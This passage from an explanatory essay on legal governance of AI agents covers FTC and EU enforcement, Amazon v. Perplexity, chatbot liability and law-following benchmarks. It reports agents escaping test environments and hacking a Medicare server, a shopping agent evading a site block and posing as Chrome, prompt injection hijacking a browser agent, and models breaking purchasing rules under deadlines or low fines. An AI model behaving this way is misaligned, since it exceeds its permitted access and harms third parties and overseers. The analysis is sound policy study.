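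The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving intent. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's use of its unfairness power against the hotel company Wyndham over weak security that had allegedly let hackers steal customers' card details, although Wyndham had not intended the thefts.

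The law the agency enforces protects consumers, and it is hard to point to a substantial injury to any consumer when an agent breaks into a government server and reads file names. An agent that empties a customer's bank account would be a much simpler case. Deception may be the more promising theory for incidents like the Medicare breach, if a company told customers it had safeguards that it lacked. The Texas attorney general is trying a similar approach in state court, suing OpenAI over claims that it marketed ChatGPT as safe, according to Bot Mutiny.

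The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order, commonly lasting 20 years, and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. The order can require outside audits, better testing or limits on a product. These requirements can suit the company's actual failures well, but they come only after something has gone wrong and do not bind a competitor with the same weakness.

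### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Union has a dedicated law, the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. By October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

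The EU's AI Act does not require companies to get a general-purpose model approved before release. The providers of the most capable models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 gives companies five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Europe's rules for algorithmic trading also require notice but not approval.

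Some lawyers argue that the law does not apply to the incidents because the agents were still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a laboratory should not have to complete a regulatory file for every experiment.

The argument against the exemption is that these tests involved a real Medicare server outside the laboratory, and the Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not fit an agent that was supposed to be looking up figures. The Commission could also argue that the duty to manage serious risks covers a model's whole life, including its development. That argument is strongest if the agent was a version, with safeguards removed, of a model already on sale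 in Europe, and weakest if it was a model that no customer had ever used.

If the lawyers are right, the law doesn't cover models during testing, when it may matter most. Companies often test their newest models before adding safeguards, and a model can do the same damage to a stranger's server whether or not anyone has paid to use the model. California addresses the equivalent problem with self-driving cars by requiring a permit for testing as well as for commercial service.

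### Amazon v. Perplexity

On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in a federal court in San Francisco. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Perplexity intended its agent to use Amazon's site, so the case depends on who can authorise that access.

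Perplexity argued that the customer can authorize the agent to use her account. She is entitled to use it herself, and the agent does only what she asks, so it should have the same permissions. If she gave a friend her password and asked him to order some batteries, few people would consider that hacking.

Amazon argued that its own consent also matters, and said it had repeatedly told Perplexity to stop. According to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and Perplexity evaded it with a software update within a day.

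The leading precedent favours Amazon. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court considered a company that logged in to Facebook with users' permission and continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The judges compared this with a man whose friend gives him permission, and her key, to collect jewellery from her safe deposit box. If he arrives at the bank with a shotgun and the bank throws him out, he needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's to go back.

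On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and granted a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit temporarily paused the order later that month while Perplexity appealed. A preliminary injunction is a judgment about who will probably win, so neither ruling settled the case.

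The dispute also concerns whether an agent must identify itself. A browser sends each website a short line of text naming the browser and its version. Amazon alleged that Comet's agent identified itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser, making its visits look like a person's. Amazon said a shopping agent should operate openly, as a delivery company does when it collects food from a restaurant. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer doesn't need to identify itself separately from the customer.

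No general American law requires an agent to identify itself to a website. California's 2019 law on bots comes close, but it only forbids using a bot with intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A program that loads web pages may not be communicating with a person.

Identification would help regulators trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, much as a licence plate does for a car. If an agent places a thousand fraudulent orders, the shop needs to know whose agent it was. But a shop that can recognise an agent can also block it, so a company has a commercial reason to disguise its agent even if the agent does nothing wrong. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and also limit the grounds on which large platforms may refuse them.

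If Amazon wins, websites with logins could in practice license agents themselves. They could set conditions, admit some agents and ban others, without a public process or a duty to give reasons. Amazon has its own shopping agents and earns a lot from advertisements that a rival's agent would skip, so Stigler's worry about firms that control entry to a market applies to Amazon at least as well as to a government office.

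Amazon's security concerns were nevertheless real. In August 2025 the rival browser company Brave showed that instructions hidden in a web page could hijack Comet's agent, which might be logged in to the user's email or shopping accounts. Amazon can't inspect Perplexity's software, and customers would probably complain to Amazon first if something went wrong.

### Doing without intent

Courts can avoid the problem by applying rules that depend on how much care a company took. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

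Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada wanted to mislead him. He received about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal decides small claims and its rulings do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough that they could apply it.

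California has put part of that reasoning into statute. Since January 1, 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants in civil lawsuits from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to the whole supply chain, from the company that made the system to the business that uses it.

AB 316 bars the defence that an AI agent acted on its own, but leaves the rest of the law unchanged. If a firm's bookkeeping agent deletes a supplier's database, the firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen a bookkeeping agent doing such a thing. The statute expressly preserves arguments about causation and foreseeability, and arguments that somebody else was partly at fault. To a jury, the foreseeability argument may sound very similar to the barred defence. The statute also doesn't remove any requirement to prove intent, so a person who sues for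 fraud over an agent's false statement must still prove that somebody knew it was false.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed a more general solution in their 2024 paper *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argued that the law should hold the people and companies behind AI systems to objective standards. A court could compare the system's conduct with a standard of reasonable care, or a stricter one, or it could presume that the system intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. Their main concern is that a company could otherwise reduce the care it owes the public by replacing an employee with software.

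The Medicare breach shows how much liability a company could avoid by using an AI agent instead of an employee. Suppose OpenAI had asked a human research assistant for the spending figures, and she had hacked into the portal to get them. She could go to prison. Her employer could also have to pay for the damage even if it had supervised her well, because employers are generally liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. When software does the same thing, nobody has committed the crime, and the victim has to prove the company was careless.

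Under an objective standard, a court would still have to decide whether to judge the agent's conduct or the developer's. A reasonable human researcher would not have broken into the server, so the agent plainly failed by that measure. If the court judges the developer instead, OpenAI could argue that its testing was as careful as any other laboratory's, and it might win if the whole industry was lax. Judging the agent comes closer to treating agents and people equally, while judging the developer gives companies an argument that no employer has when an employee breaks in somewhere.

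The presumption of intent also has drawbacks in fields where intent separates honest from dishonest conduct. Spoofing is an example, because honest traders also cancel many orders when prices move. If regulators presumed bad intent whenever an agent cancelled an order, they would treat a lot of ordinary trading as spoofing. They would need a rule about a specific pattern, such as an agent repeatedly withdrawing large orders just after profiting on the other side of the market.

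The objection is stronger in criminal law, because a conviction carries moral blame and sometimes prison, and courts are rightly reluctant to impose either on people who meant no harm. Objective standards are easier to defend when the result is compensation or a corporate fine. But they work only after someone has noticed the harm, which is one reason some scholars would rather require developers to build agents that obey the law.

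## Proposals for governing general-purpose agents

Legal scholars and officials have proposed several ways to control general-purpose agents before they do harm, or to make any harm easier to trace. The proposals overlap, and some people worked on several of them, but they differ over who has to do the work and who checks it.

| Proposal | Who must act | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design agents to obey the law | Mainly developers and the companies that deploy agents | Before use in government; elsewhere mostly after a violation | Evaluators before government use, courts afterwards |
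| Extend liability and keep better records | Whoever can best prevent the harm or pay for it | Records during use, liability after harm | Outside auditors and courts |
| Give agents identifiers | Companies that run agents for users | Whenever an agent deals with a website, a person or another agent | The other party, and investigators after an incident |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that use agents | Before and during use | The organisation itself |
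| License developers | Developers of the most capable models | Before release, and possibly before training | A regulator, with outside testers |

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Law-Following AI* that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, roughly as broad as those on people, and require developers to build agents that meet them. An agent would stay loyal to its user but refuse to break the law on the user's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this mirrors the law on human agents, who must obey the law whatever their employer orders.

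O'Keefe and his co-authors call an agent that would follow illegal orders an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments using such agents, because human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders and software might not. They propose that a government could use an agent in a sensitive role only after evaluators had tested how reliably it follows the law and it had reached a minimum score.

O'Keefe and colleagues are less certain about what the law should require of private companies. It could make developers take reasonable care that their agents are law-following, or make companies strictly liable for deploying agents that are not. It could also require companies to disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how well the agents do so. If an agent that was not law-following tricked somebody into a bad contract, the law could let the victim cancel it.

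Older proposals to automate legal compliance assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. Language models can read the statutes themselves, which makes the idea more practical. Following the law also has a political advantage over following the values that AI companies already choose when they train models to refuse some requests, because elected legislatures write laws and courts settle disputes about what they mean. But this argument depends on a country having elections and independent courts. In a dictatorship, an agent that obeyed every law might report its user for criticising the government.

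Somebody would also have to decide which laws agents must follow, since O'Keefe and colleagues accept that obeying every law could be too burdensome. Existing laws may also miss some harms. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act that is harmless when one person does it can cause damage when software does it at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents might learn to get around rules that stop people from manipulating a market. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that these proposals rely heavily on the common law and neglect other legal systems.

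### Do agents obey the law now?

Conduct rules and licences both depend on agents obeying the law even when breaking it would help them complete a task. A company cannot watch every step its agent takes, and a regulator that licenses an agent has to predict how it will behave.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant, to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. They instructed the models to keep costs down and mentioned a state environmental regulation covering purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with the environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took five days longer to deliver. The researchers ran each version of the request 25 times.

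When the instructions stated that the regulation required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models always chose one. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash but stayed at 100% for five models. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. Shavell's firm makes the same calculation when the expected fine is too low. Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving penalties out of the instructions for models like Gemini, but an agent with internet access could look them up.

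Deadlines lowered compliance more. In one version, the instructions described the regulation without telling the models to obey it and mentioned the small fine. When the user also said the order was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, brought only Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%. Four models reached between 35% and 45%, and the other seven stayed at 16% or below.

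Across all wordings and fines, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. These figures overstate law-breaking, because in a third of the combinations the assistant was told that certified suppliers were optional. The differences between models are still useful to a buyer or regulator, especially since neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted them.

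In 96% of 6,743 violations, the AI assistant recommended an uncertified supplier even though its explanation mentioned the regulation. An auditor could find most of these violations by reading the logs. A prosecutor could use them to show that the software had processed the rule, but not that anyone at the company knew about the violation.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) compared how eleven models and 176 people picked images for a website, merchandise and an investor presentation. Half of the 200 available images were free to use, and half were similar-looking stock photographs under copyright. The reliable way to tell them apart was to read the copyright notice in each file's data. The table gives the share of attempts that ended with a copyrighted image, averaged over the three tasks.

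| Instructions | People | Claude 4.5 Opus | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 36% | 38% | 50% |
| Respect copyright | 2% | 11% | 25% |
| Hurry | 36% | 40% | 54% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 48% | 21% | 66% |

Without a reminder, neither people nor agents did much better than picking at random, which would produce a violation half the time. The researchers reviewed 100 of the agents' violations and found that in about 45% the agent had never opened the notice. In others it read the notice but assumed, as a human designer reasonably might, that the user had already bought the rights because the file was in the project folder.

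People did better than every model when told to respect copyright. But the percentages imply only about 15 people for each combination of task and instruction, so their 2% rate represents one person out of about 45. If people's true rate were 10%, close to that of the best models, a result this low would occur about one time in twenty.

People did worse when told not to worry about licences than with neutral instructions, and so did the four open-weight models. All seven proprietary models did better, perhaps because any mention of licences prompted them to check. The companies' training seems to have made their models resist a user's invitation to ignore the law, which is encouraging for law-following AI. The results are less encouraging for a regulator who can supervise only the companies, because anyone can download and run the open-weight models.

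The models in the copyright test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Each experiment tested only a single choice. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests for breaches of EU law during harmless requests, doesn't cover tasks with several steps either. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark that follows an agent through a whole task, because a correct final answer doesn't show how the agent got it. An agent that found Australia's spending figures by breaking into a server would pass a test that checked only the figures.

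### Liability and identifiers

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started from the law on people who act for others, such as trustees and company directors. He explained why the usual ways of controlling such people work badly on software. Bonuses and fines do not motivate a system that has no use for money, and training it to seek money could put its goals in conflict with its user's. People can't effectively supervise software that acts much faster than they do. Many of an agent's failures also come from incompetence, which incentives do not fix.

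Some models in the purchasing experiment did respond to fines, but they treated them as a cost to the company. A stated penalty therefore influences such an agent only if it outweighs what the company saves by breaking the rule.

Kolt wants agents to take account of people other than their users, outsiders to be able to see what agents do, and someone to be liable for harm. Under ordinary agency law, an employer's liability depends partly on how much control it has over the worker, so a company could reduce its liability by giving its AI agent more freedom. Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. He would also borrow the rule that makes employers liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising the people who work for them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) criticises him for not explaining how developers could build these duties into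 agents.

Liability requires knowing whose agent caused the harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that the companies running agents attach identifiers to some of the agents' actions, linking each one to an agent, its user and the companies behind it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed this idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposing that each running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session, have its own identifier, with information such as safety certificates and past incidents. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance history.

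An agent's identifier has to be hard to fake, because somebody could alter one in transit, invent one, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures can deal with some of this. Sensitive details such as the user's name might be visible only to the authorities. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that identifiers could help people stop a particular agent during an incident, but that attackers could steal them or use them to pick targets.

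Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. They think services should not shut out agents without identifiers, though a bank might slow down their requests. This protects people who run their own software but also leaves a way around the system. An identifier would have helped Amazon recognise Perplexity's shopping agent, but it would probably not have exposed the Medicare breach, because nobody at the agency knew there was anything to trace.

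### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework contains the most detailed official advice on agents among these proposals, and it applies to organisations that use agents, whether or not they built them. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

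IMDA advises organisations to give each agent only the tools and data it needs, and never more authority than the person it acts for. Each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. A human should approve irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. IMDA also prefers technical limits to written instructions, and the purchasing experiment supports that preference. A company that removed uncertified suppliers from the assistant's list would not need to worry about how the assistant responded to deadlines.

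One of the framework's examples is Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do and whether staff could undo it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem, and an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

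The framework's weakness is that companies check themselves. Dayos audits a sample of its agent's automatic work every two weeks, but the framework doesn't require a careless company to do the same. Data protection authorities in Britain, Spain and France have also published material on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

### Licences for developers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues including O'Keefe and Kolt, proposed regulating the developers of models capable enough to threaten public safety. Developers would assess the risks before release, let outsiders examine the model and keep monitoring it afterwards. Regulators would require developers to register and report, and would set standards and enforce them, possibly by licensing.

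In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a licensing agency to a US Senate committee. *Frontier AI Regulation* also had co-authors who worked for AI companies. Stigler would have expected this, since a leading company can benefit from a licence that its future competitors must also get. The risk may still be real, and the companies' staff knew the models best.

Governments have since adopted much of the proposal but mostly left out the licensing requirement. The EU's AI Act and Australia's planned law both put duties on developers without requiring approval before release. California's 2025 law on advanced models, SB 53, likewise relies on published safety plans and incident reports. China comes closest to licensing. Companies there must file many public chatbots and similar services with the authorities before launch, but officials mainly check for forbidden content.

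O'Keefe and colleagues favour testing agents before governments use them, but are hesitant about requiring approval for private agents. They think a badly designed scheme could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. Keeping powerful agents in few hands would also carry risks.

### What carries over from driving

Driverless cars came with several things that made them easier to regulate. General-purpose agents have few of them, though legislators could create some.

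| Feature of driving | Do general-purpose agents have it? | What lawmakers could create | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written code of conduct | Yes, spread over every field of law | More rules that don't depend on intent | One short code for every task |
| Operational design domain | Not by default | Limits on tools, data and spending | A boundary that leaves the agent fully general |
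| Visible vehicle with a number plate | No | Identifiers that banks, shops and websites check | Reliable identifiers for agents whose operators want to hide |
| Compulsory insurance | Not as a general rule | Required cover for companies that run agents | Cover for losses too large for any insurer |
| Crash reporting | Only for some developers | Duties to monitor agents and report incidents | Reports of harm that nobody detects |
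| Human benchmark | For a few tasks | More benchmarks, one task at a time | A single rate for everything agents do |

**Code of conduct.** Traffic law mostly covers things a camera can record, such as speeding or running a red light. An agent that books travel, writes to customers and moves money is subject to contract, privacy, consumer and criminal law, possibly in several countries at once. Much of that law, by contrast, depends on what somebody knew or intended. Legislators can rewrite particular offences, as Australia may do with its "failure to prevent" offence, but they would have to do so separately in each field of law.

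Dayos in effect gave its agent an operational design domain by deciding which requests it could handle. This works for a company that needs an agent for a known job, but less well for an agent that operates a web browser, which can do nearly anything a person can do online and would lose much of its usefulness if restricted. The limit also has to be enforced technically, because OpenAI's research agent had a narrow assignment but could still reach the Medicare portal.

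**Agent identifiers.** An agent can be harder to trace than a car with a number plate, because it can start other agents that each deal with a different company. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each new agent's identifier to that of the agent that created it, so that investigators can follow the chain. This relies on the companies that run agents to attach the identifiers, and someone running a downloaded model on a home computer could leave them off.

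**Insurance.** A car insurer can estimate risk from millions of past claims and miles. Agents have no such record, and how much damage they could do depends on what the user connects them to. Insurers could start with agents that do one thing, as with malpractice cover for AI prescribing in Utah. For general-purpose agents, they would probably exclude the worst losses or cap what they pay, which would leave Shavell's problem of firms that can't pay for the harm they cause largely unsolved.

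**Crash reports.** A company takes a risk if it hides a crash, because crashes usually leave damage and a witness. An agent that breaks into a computer system may leave neither, so a law that sets a reporting deadline would also have to require companies to monitor their agents. Lawmakers would need to define an incident too. If the definition included every time a website blocked an agent, regulators would receive more reports than they could review.

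Waymo's crash rate can be judged against a human benchmark because a mile driven by a person is roughly comparable to a mile driven by a Waymo on the same streets. General-purpose agents have no such unit, since one task may be a web search and the next a bank transfer. Copyright-Bench shows that researchers can measure people and agents on the same narrow task, but they would struggle to find the human rate of break-ins and fraud because many offences are never discovered.

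### The strongest case for each approach

Conduct rules already cover every field an agent might enter. Nobody could list all the tasks a general-purpose agent might do, so a licensing examiner could test only a tiny sample. Even those results would be a poor guide to the agent a customer uses, because customers add their own instructions and tools. In the purchasing experiment, information about a weak fine lowered a perfect score to 34%. A certificate awarded before that change would have been accurate when issued but would not have predicted the drop.

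Conduct rules also cover both the people who use agents and the companies that make them, and they let a new firm start without waiting for official approval. If an agent causes a new kind of harm, a court can apply a general duty of care right away, whereas a licensing office would need to write new conditions. The main weakness is enforcement. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also calls it naive to assume that the legal order will simply adapt to systems far more capable than people.

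The case for licensing is strongest when payment could not repair the harm, either because people have died or because the damages exceed what the developer could pay. In the second case, Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies even to a very rich company. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion plans a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, perhaps by helping someone make a dangerous virus. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer's expected liability is only $10 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the risk.

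A licence aimed at this kind of harm could require regulators to test for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks or helping with biological weapons, and to check the developer's safeguards against misuse and theft. This would be far less work than certifying the agent for every task, including legal work, purchasing and booking travel.

Licensing general-purpose agents would still be hard. Testers may miss an ability that users discover later, and a model may behave differently once someone gives it new tools. To apply to accidents like the Medicare breach, a licence would also have to cover testing, as California's permits do for cars. A regulator can take a suspended robotaxi company's cars off the road, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
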